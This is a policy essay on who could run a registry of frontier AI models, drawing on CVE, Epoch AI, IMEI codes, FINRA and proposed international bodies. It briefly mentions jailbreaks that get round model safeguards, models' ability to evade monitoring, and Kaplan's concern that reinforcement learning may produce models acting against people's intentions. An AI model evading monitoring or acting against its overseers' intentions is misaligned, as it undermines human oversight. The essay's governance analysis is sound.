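Organisations other than MITRE, called numbering authorities, assign most of the numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), each works within an agreed scope, which for a software maker is usually its own products. Open-source projects, research groups and national response teams also serve as numbering authorities. MITRE is the authority of last resort for flaws that nobody else covers. The CVE Program says it had 24 numbering authorities in 2016, and MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* reports more than 400, from 40 countries.

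Authorities can receive numbers in blocks, before they have flaws to assign them to. Suppose a router maker holds a block of 50 for the year. The public list shows all 50 as "reserved", with no details. In March a researcher privately reports a flaw, and the company assigns it one of the numbers. They can now refer to the flaw by number without revealing anything about it to outsiders. In June the company releases a repair and publishes the entry, with a description and at least one public reference. If it has used only 40 numbers by the end of the year, the programme marks the other ten as "rejected". Jericho (2021), in *The Rundown*, points out that a number appears as reserved as soon as it joins an authority's pool, so a reserved number does not prove that a flaw exists. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), an authority that loses its status also returns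 its unused numbers for rejection.

A registry of AI models could use this method. Developer A could reserve an identifier for M before pre-training, and its cloud provider, its auditor and the regulator could all use that identifier in their documents while the public entry stayed blank.

The CVE Program is voluntary and has no legal power over software makers, but it can attract them by offering some control over how flaws in their products become public. A company that becomes a numbering authority gets the first opportunity to number those flaws, and the board may revoke its status if it repeatedly breaks the rules. An older policy also limited the supply of new numbers to authorities that had made numbers public without publishing the entries behind them. If an authority's overdue entries came to more than 5% of the numbers it had made public in the past year, it could get only one new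 number for each overdue entry it published.

One expert told CyberScoop that some software makers may hope to reduce attacks by saying less about each flaw. Alec Summers of MITRE replied that the system limits concealment, particularly when an outside researcher has found a flaw that the company denies. That check depends on outsiders having the product. Anyone who buys a router can look for its flaws, but nobody outside Developer A can examine M while A keeps it on its own computers. A voluntary registry of models would therefore put much less pressure on developers to disclose than the CVE programme puts on software makers.

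### The funding crisis of April 2025

The CVE list has continued through five changes of US president, while the federal reporting duty for large training runs ended after its first. In April 2025, however, the list came within hours of closing to new entries.

On 15 April MITRE confirmed that its funding for the programme would lapse the next day. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025), MITRE said that existing entries would stay online but that it would add no new ones after 16 April. Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE executive, warned of damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools and critical infrastructure. CISA used an option to extend the contract late on 15 April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension ran for eleven months.

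CISA denies that money was short. Matt Hartman, then its acting head of cybersecurity, described "a contract administration issue", and his successor, Nick Andersen, called it a "workflow issue", according to CPO Magazine. If they are right, the episode is more worrying for anyone designing a registry, because unfinished paperwork nearly ended the programme without anyone deciding to end it.

In response, a group of board members launched the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to keep the programme stable and independent, as Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025) noted. The foundation hoped to combine public and private money. MITRE, not the foundation, still operates the list.

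The EU opened its own vulnerability database the following month. A 2022 directive had already required it, though some people took it as a reaction to the crisis. The database is a poor substitute for the American list. In *CVE at a Crossroads* (2025), Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, explain that it is built on CVE numbers, so it would need a new source of identifiers if MITRE stopped issuing them. They fear that if governments and companies lose faith in CVE, several numbering systems will replace it, and defenders will waste time working out which flaw an alert refers to.

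Their remedy is for an international body with many funders to issue the numbers and keep the catalogue, and for each government to build whatever services it wants on top. This division might also suit AI models. A nonprofit could issue identifiers and publish the list of models, while each government kept its own confidential entries and imposed its own fines.

CISA has opposed any such move. Andersen makes its case in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, arguing that the agency answers to the American people and that private bodies would put "shareholder value over national security". The first point has some merit, since voters have no control over a foundation's directors. The second doesn't apply to MITRE or the CVE Foundation, because neither has shareholders. A nonprofit's conflicts of interest come from its donors, and a foundation that depended on donations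 from software companies might well be slow to discipline them. Andersen also calls CISA a neutral steward, which other governments may doubt.

### The programme in late 2026

CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract so that it is no longer close to expiring. In *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, Brumfield cites sources who think the programme has moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. A copy of the report on longform.social quotes the minutes of a January 2026 meeting at which the board learned there would be "no funding cliff in March". This makes another sudden lapse less likely, but the US government is still the only funder, as it has been from the start.

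CISA has outsized influence because it provides all the funding, according to Tod Beardsley, a board member who used to work at CISA, on the blog of the security company runZero. It holds only three of the board's 24 seats and appoints none of the other members. The board officially oversees MITRE but finds it hard to direct, because MITRE's contract is with CISA. Beardsley is "desperate" for the authority to make MITRE update its website and to raise the quality of entries.

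According to Beardsley, an amendment proposed for the annual US defence bill would make CISA's control of the programme explicit in law and cut the board to at most 15 members. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members and could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Money approved by Congress would no longer expire at the end of a fiscal year, and foreign governments could contribute. Congress would still have to approve the money, so the amendment would protect the programme better against late paperwork than against funding cuts.

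Beardsley's main worry is that other countries will set up their own numbering once the list is formally an American government programme, though he acknowledges that they cooperate happily enough with NASA. CISA has reservations about the details, and its officials warned against rules that would make the programme hard to adapt, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Calvert-led priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate's version did not mention CVE when Beardsley wrote, so the two chambers would have to negotiate over the amendment even if the House kept it.

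The workload has meanwhile grown, largely because researchers now use AI to find flaws. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, or about 260 a day. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of entries. Experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released baseline figures for measuring progress, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that the official who led the agency's work on vulnerabilities was about to leave.

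### Paying for an AI registry

CVE's history suggests that a nonprofit with one funder depends on having its contract renewed. It may operate through many changes of government, but only if each new government continues the funding.

A registry of frontier models would be much easier to protect because it would be far smaller. If it employed ten people and cost $3 million a year, a $6 million reserve would keep it open for two years without income, which is ample time to resolve a contract dispute or find another sponsor. Five governments could also split the cost equally, so losing one would cut the budget by only a fifth, although each would be tempted to let the others pay. A levy on registrants, like New York's, would be steadier than either, but it would make the operator depend on the companies whose entries it checks.

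The overseer also needs to be able to change operators. MITRE's CVE Program contact page lists the CVE name and logo as its trademarks, and Leiserson and colleagues complain that the status of the programme's intellectual property is unclear. A successor might therefore take over the work without the name everyone uses. The contract for an AI registry should give the overseer the name, data and software from the first day. Otherwise a body chosen for its independence could become very hard to replace. That matters because control of a private operator can change hands, as the attempted sale of the .org internet registry showed.

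### What a nonprofit can learn without legal powers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, keeps a public database of AI models that had more than 3,000 entries by 2025. No law requires anyone to give it information, so its staff work from research papers, company announcements, news reports and published model weights. They focus on "notable" models, which have advanced the state of the art, been widely cited, come into wide use or mattered historically. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, when the EU had not yet published its own list.

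When a developer discloses enough, the estimate is straightforward. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion weights and that it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches the total that Meta itself published.

Other developers disclose much less. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training computation from its March 2023 technical report. Epoch estimated that the training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In such cases, Epoch's staff may start from reports of how many chips a developer used and for how long. Without such reports, they may compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training is better known. Test scores are a weak guide to training computation, because a developer with more efficient methods can reach the same score with fewer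 operations.

Epoch labels its figures by how far off they might be. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of about three, and "speculative" means a factor of about thirty. Suppose Epoch estimated M's final total correctly, at 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. A "confident" label would give a range of 3.6 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^26, which is entirely above the EU threshold but extends to both sides of the American one. A "speculative" label would lower the bottom of the range to 3.6 × 10^24, so M might not be covered by any of the laws. Both ranges are far wider than the 30% margin the European Commission allows for a developer's own estimate.

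The database is weakest on the models and training runs that a government most needs to know about. Meta and several Chinese developers have published the size and training data of large models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave no training totals for their flagship models of 2024 and 2025, so outsiders had only estimates. Outsiders also cannot list a model that its developer has never announced, or a training run that is still being planned.

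Epoch also tracks large data centres, which are harder to hide, using satellite images and construction permits. This gives it part of a register of computing sites without anyone having to file reports with it. It can estimate how much power a site has and roughly how many chips the site could hold, but not what the chips are being used for.

Estimates like these could help a regulator find companies that should have filed. If Epoch were "confident" that an unregistered company had trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the low end of the range would be about 1.7 × 10^26. New York's office would then have good reason to ask the company for its records, though the estimate alone would hardly support a fine.

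### Whether a private registry binds only its members

In a footnote about AI agents, Hadfield doubts that private registration can ever be enough, because it binds only members and the people who deal with them. Suppose an AI agent orders goods, and its private registry requires users to pay for whatever their agents buy. A seller that accepted the registry's terms can enforce that rule, but a cyclist knocked down by the agent's delivery robot never accepted those terms and has no right to learn from the registry who sent the robot. Hadfield adds that private schemes would divide the field, each with its own members.

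The cyclist's problem is smaller with models, because everyone knows who develops the most widely used ones. An anonymous release built on someone else's published weights is an exception. But the government would also be an outsider. If Developer A joined a private registry and then failed to report M, the registry could expel A or perhaps sue it for breach of contract. The government would have no right to read A's entry and no grounds to fine it. A could also choose the registry with the weakest requirements.

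The largest cloud providers could still use their contracts to bar customers from training a model above 10^26 FLOP without registering it. That would cover most developers that rent their chips, including many that would never have joined voluntarily. It would not cover A if A owned its data centre and used M only for its own research.

Hadfield's objection is much weaker once a statute requires the filing. Every developer above the threshold must then file, whoever keeps the database, and the law can give officials a right to read the entries. The nonprofit would still lack the power to investigate. Its staff might notice that A's training total looked too low for the chips it had rented, but they would have to ask the agency to demand the cloud provider's bills. The agency would then need its own staff who understood why the total looked wrong.

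## An industry consortium as operator

The people best able to notice that a training total looks wrong mostly work for the developers. An industry consortium, which the developers would fund and govern, could hire some of them or borrow their time. Its committees could also update what the registry records as the technology changes. A form written in 2023 might have asked only about pre-training, yet reinforcement learning accounts for five-sixths of M's computation. A technical committee could add a field for reinforcement learning at its next meeting, while an agency would usually have to publish a draft rule and wait for comments.

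The members would also pay for the registry. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American body to test the most powerful models before release. He wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", so that it could attract top technical staff and afford large-scale tests (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The argument for industry funding is stronger for a testing laboratory than for a database, which costs far less. Developers can also pay for a registry without running it, as they will in New York.

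Supporters claim that developers will tell their peers things they would keep from a government. If Developer A finds that one of its models gives a novice useful help with a dangerous experiment, it can warn its rivals, who can check their own models for the same problem and cannot fine A. An official who heard the same news might open an investigation. The argument works for hazards but not for plans, because A would probably rather tell an official the date and size of its next training run than tell its competitors.

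### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Developers already share information about hazards through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, as The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they share information about flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get round a model's safeguards, about attempts to break into or manipulate models, and about "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

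The agreement does not cover the ordinary contents of a registry. A could warn the other members about M's ability to carry out cyberattacks without telling them M's size, how much computation was used to train it, who owns A or when A's next training run will start. Sharing is also voluntary, so if A reports nothing, the other members cannot tell whether it found nothing or withheld what it found.

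In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned against conflating this kind of exchange with formal incident reporting, because a mechanism built for both may do neither well. The Forum describes voluntary briefings to government as something that may be informal and shaped by mutual agreement, whereas a registry needs fixed rules. The Forum could run a registry, but it would have to build one separately from these exchanges.

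### How phone makers get their codes

Every mobile phone has a 15-digit number called an IMEI, which it sends to the network when it connects. The first eight digits are the Type Allocation Code, which identifies the model of phone. The next six are a serial number that the maker assigns, and the last is a check digit, calculated from the others to catch typing errors.

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, controls the type codes and appoints bodies in several countries to issue them. A maker applies with its name, the brand, the model and technical details such as the radio bands the phone uses, and receives a code for that model alone. Each code covers up to a million phones because serial numbers have six digits, so a phone that sells 30 million units needs at least 30 codes. The GSMA keeps a database of the codes, which network operators use to identify what kind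 of device has connected.

The GSMA has no legal power over phone makers. Makers comply because networks can refuse to connect a phone without a valid IMEI, and a phone that cannot connect is hard to sell. Some governments add pressure, as India did in 2009 when it ordered its networks to cut off phones without valid IMEIs.

The scheme is much better at issuing codes than at ensuring each phone has its own. In 2020 police in the Indian city of Meerut reported that more than 13,500 phones were using the same IMEI. A network can easily check that a number is in the database, but not that the phone sending it is the one that should have it. A cloud provider that asked a customer for a registered model's identifier would have the same difficulty, because a developer could give an old model's identifier while training a new one.

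The GSMA also differs from the consortium that AI developers would probably form. Its core members are network operators, which buy phones and connect them, though phone makers belong too. The operators want accurate codes and can turn away a maker that doesn't have them. The closest equivalent in AI would be an association of cloud providers and large business customers. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the largest cloud providers, also develop their own models, so they would sometimes be enforcing the requirement on themselves.

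### The register of brokers

American stockbrokers must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation funded by its member firms. FINRA runs the Central Registration Depository, a database of brokers' employment, qualifications and disciplinary history, and publishes much of this information on a website called BrokerCheck. A firm files a form for each broker it employs and generally has 30 days to report later events, such as a customer's complaint of fraud.

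FINRA can insist on this because the Securities Exchange Act requires firms that trade for the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and, with few exceptions, to join a registered securities association, of which FINRA is the only one. FINRA can demand documents from its members and ban people from the industry for refusing. It runs the register under the oversight of the SEC, which approves its rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its directors for serious failures.

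Even with this backing, the register lost a good deal of useful information. A broker may ask arbitrators in a FINRA-run forum to recommend deleting a customer's allegation on the grounds that it is false, clearly mistaken or about somebody else. A court then has to confirm the decision. In *Deleting Misconduct*, Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021) examined 6,660 requests from 2007 to 2016. Arbitrators granted most of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers with deletions were afterwards 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, which suggests that some of the deleted allegations had merit.

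The comparison suggests that the deleted records would have helped investors decide whom to avoid. It doesn't prove that deletion caused the later misconduct, because some brokers sell riskier products or have more customers who complain, and they may attract more allegations anyway. Brokers obtained deletions partly because customers who had already settled had little reason to turn up and oppose them. Since 2023, three specially trained arbitrators have all had to agree before recommending most deletions, and state regulators may take part.

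A registry of AI models would come under similar pressure over failed tests and safety incidents. It could let a developer attach a correction but keep the original entry available to officials, so that a successful complaint would not destroy the evidence.

### The developers' planned standards body

Hassabis modeled his testing body on FINRA, and OpenAI and Anthropic are working with Google on a version of it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They now plan to proceed without it and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The new body is meant to set safety standards, but it would also be an obvious choice to run an industry registry.

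Without government backing, the companies would have FINRA's structure but not the source of its power. A developer could decline to join, or leave when the rules became inconvenient. Federal support looked more likely in July, when the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator like FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By mid-September, President Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

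The courts' demand for public supervision has already limited FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, has asked whether a similar body for AI would be constitutional. His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), starts from the view that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks. A consortium that kept a database and reported non-filers to an agency would be fairly safe constitutionally, unless it could also take a model off the market itself.

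*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper whose three authors include two former government AI officials, proposes that industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". A similar split would suit a registry well, with developers paying for the database and the government deciding who must file and what. This would sacrifice some of the speed that makes a consortium attractive, since its members could no longer add a compulsory field on their own.

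### What competitors may tell one another

An industry registry could also break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals simply agree to produce less, courts usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any good. They are more lenient when rivals exchange information, and weigh the benefits against the harm.

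Sharing plans for training runs through a consortium can weaken competition even if nobody agrees to slow down. Suppose a developer plans to start a large run in March and learns from the consortium's database that its two closest rivals will train nothing comparable before the autumn. It can postpone its own run to save money, and its customers then wait longer for a better model.

In health care guidance that other industries also followed, American regulators said they would not normally challenge an exchange of prices or costs if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. They withdrew the guidance in 2023. A register of planned runs would not have met these conditions anyway, because plans concern the future and there are so few frontier developers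 that an average would hide little. The safer design is for independent staff to hold the entries and show them only to officials. The Frontier Model Forum has been cautious even about sharing information on hazards, spending a year with its members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The legal risk is real. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed national class of paying users. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object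 to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. A waiver from the executive branch would still leave the companies open to private lawsuits, because a promise by federal enforcers not to sue does not bind private plaintiffs. Congress could grant an exemption that also barred private suits. Guidance from regulators would protect the companies less, because judges might respect it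 but would not have to follow it.

Filing under a statute carries much less antitrust risk than exchanging information by agreement. A company that sends its training total to a body named in law is obeying a legal order, and its rivals learn nothing if the operator keeps the entry confidential. Government supervision can reduce the risk further. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust case over share sales because the SEC already regulated the conduct closely and the two bodies of law would have conflicted. A standards body without government oversight could hardly use that defence.

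### Perplexity as a shared measure

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed a number that developers could report and use to set common limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. For each token in a passage, one takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T), and perplexity = e^loss.

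Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores along with the proposal, including those for an unreleased internal model. He admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were too urgent to wait (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on all the leading developers to agree on limits. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post did not specify the first limit, who would check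 compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Two competitors had disclosed closely guarded figures within about two weeks, without any law requiring it. But Kaplan thought loss was a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

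Kaplan's best evidence came from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. He also fears that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

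In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much perplexity leaves out. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved over time about half as fast as the best models did overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

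Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. Kaplan likewise thinks a developer could worsen a model's score while barely reducing the model's ability.

Even honestly reported perplexities are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Developer A's model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and Developer B's model splits it into 800 longer tokens with an average loss of 2.5. The total loss is 2,000 in both cases, so the models predicted the passage equally well, yet their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing total loss by the number of characters makes the results comparable, provided both companies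 use the same passage and neither has trained on it. An operator trusted by both could keep a secret set of texts for this, but it would need to run the models itself to keep the texts secret.

The two companies disagree less about a registry than about a limit, because a registry can include several measures, while a limit has to rest on one that everyone accepts. Kaplan wants to track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI could report perplexity alongside all three. Developers would also have less reason to distort a figure if it triggered no restrictions. However, any member of a consortium could resist including a measure that made it look bad or revealed too much, and the other members could not easily force it to comply.

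### Companies outside the consortium

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum in 2024 were American, and the planned standards body began with three companies. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to his largest rivals writing them. A developer in his position might reasonably refuse to send its training plans to a registry those rivals controlled.

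A statute could require companies outside the consortium to file, as the Securities Exchange Act does with brokers. But FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has more than 3,000 member firms of very different sizes, and its public governors outnumber those from industry. A frontier AI consortium might have ten members, with two or three paying most of the bills. The statute could let outsiders file without joining, cap their filing fee, and bar the registry's staff from showing entries to members.

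Both Hadfield's duty on buyers and a rule about deployment would reach foreign developers that want American customers. Under Hassabis's proposal, as the Council on Foreign Relations describes it, participation would start as voluntary and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. Such a registry would not replace filings elsewhere, since the Council's authors expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that industry funds.

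Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, are harder to reach. A Chinese company may put a model online without selling anything in the United States or having an office there. Congress could forbid American cloud providers to offer the model until somebody had registered it, and a provider that wanted to offer it might file the entry itself. But the provider would have to copy the figure for total training compute from whatever the developer had published, and could not check it. The rule also would not affect companies that downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own computers.

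## An international body as operator

A company that trains a model in one country and releases the weights online may have users in a hundred other countries the same day. Only the country where the model was trained could have required the company to report the training run. An international registry would matter most to the other countries, because it would let them see records they cannot require anyone to file.

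Most countries are in this position. Epoch AI surveyed AI supercomputers in 2025 and found about 75% of their total computing power in the United States and 15% in China. This concentration also makes a shared registry more practical, since very few governments would supply most of the entries. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). He adds that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

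An international operator could also let developers file once instead of separately with each government. If ten developers each had to register with five governments and confirm their entries twice a year, they would send 100 forms a year. If a single operator passed each entry on to the five governments, they would send 20, and officials would not have to work out whether five differently worded entries described the same model. The EU already offers this saving on a smaller scale, because one notification to the Commission covers 27 countries. But those countries have given the Commission the power to make companies file and to fine them, which hardly any other international body has.

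Governments that fear each other's AI projects may benefit most from a shared registry. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from satellite images that a rival country has built a data centre for 100,000 chips. The agency cannot tell whether the rival is using the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a model to design weapons, so it may advise its government to assume the worst. A declaration of the site's purpose could be false, but it would give analysts a specific claim to test against other evidence.

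The United States and Russia kept a record like this for their long-range nuclear weapons under the New START treaty. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, the two governments exchanged databases every six months, and each could send inspectors to the other's bases. The arrangement worked from 2011 until the pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. No international organisation ran it, so it is better evidence for a common record than for an international operator.

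### What the proposed bodies would record

Belfield's International AI Agency would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would likewise spread the benefits of frontier models as well as monitor their development. It would grow out of existing cooperation in five phases:

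1. Government AI safety institutes test a new generation of models.
2. The institutes build a network for sharing data and running joint tests.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at the international AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether companies and countries comply.
5. The agency tries out inspections of data centres.

At first the agency would check paperwork, for instance whether a company had published the safety policy it promised and had notified the right government before releasing a model. Later it might monitor chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that show how heavily a chip is being used without revealing what it is computing.

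Developers would still notify their own governments of planned training runs. The agency would harmonise the national forms and check that people followed the rules, so its own files would mostly concern compliance. The part of Belfield's plan most like a registry is in a separate Secure Chips Agreement among the United States and its allies, who would give each advanced AI chip an identifier and log every transfer from the factory to the data centre to destruction. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips; the manufacturer TSMC; and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Countries that did not meet the agency's safeguards could not import the chips. This threat is serious because chips become outdated within a few years, which makes them hard to stockpile.

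*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would have less contact with companies. This International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions. It would examine whether a country had adequate rules for civilian AI and enforced them, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how well countries supervise their airlines. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell chips to those countries. The organisation's record would therefore list countries and their audit results. It could certify Developer A's home country without having any information about M.

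This design protects trade secrets well because A's technical details stay with its own government. It offers little assurance to a country that distrusts that government, and it does not cover military projects.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people, would have an international body record much more. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Member countries would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities and declare the chips to a new technical body. They would also report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. Larger runs would be illegal, as would using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing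 model further. Training M would be illegal, since its pre-training used 18 times the first limit and its reinforcement learning 900 times the second.

A limit of 16 chips fits the limits on training. At the speed the European Commission assumes in its worked example, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore do little harm with it alone, though someone who secretly linked many small clusters could evade the rule.

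The register in MIRI's draft treaty is meant to enforce a ban, so a country that wants to break the ban has a strong reason to file falsely. That is why the draft relies so heavily on tracking chips. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

In all three designs, national governments stand between the developer and the international body. None of the designs would by itself give A a single form to fill in, although Belfield wants companies to stop having to provide "slightly different information in a dozen different ways". A single form would require governments to accept a common filing in place of their own, which they could agree to do without creating an agency.

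### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

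The call neither creates an institution nor mentions a registry. Its phrase "enable verification" could mean inspectors, or only shared tools that governments use to check one another. Still, an institution that had to convene states when a model crossed a threshold would need some way to find out, and compulsory filing is the obvious one. Because the call refers to capabilities, developers would have to file test results as well as records of training computation.

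The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By 25 September the number of countries had risen to 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen signed as the Commission's president, but the leaders of only eight of the EU's 27 member states were among the first signatories. Her signature shows that the Commission supports the idea, but it would need authorisation from the member states to negotiate a treaty.

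The countries that did not sign matter more for a registry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as not having signed by 22 September. Stanciuc also reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

The day after the launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and will watch the technology through its own Department of Justice (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). In June, a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, had already presented partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative to global governance (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance*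 (2026)).

China has been less hostile. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), though it has not joined the call. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that each country should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should proceed by consensus, 尚 and 谭 reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). If a body needed consensus to demand new information, a single objector could block the demand.

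Some American developers are more open to the idea than their government. At the same Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify what others were doing, and Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, notes that the body the coalition wants resembles one Anthropic had proposed. The companies could voluntarily submit entries to such a body, but they could not commit the US government to a treaty or speak for their competitors.

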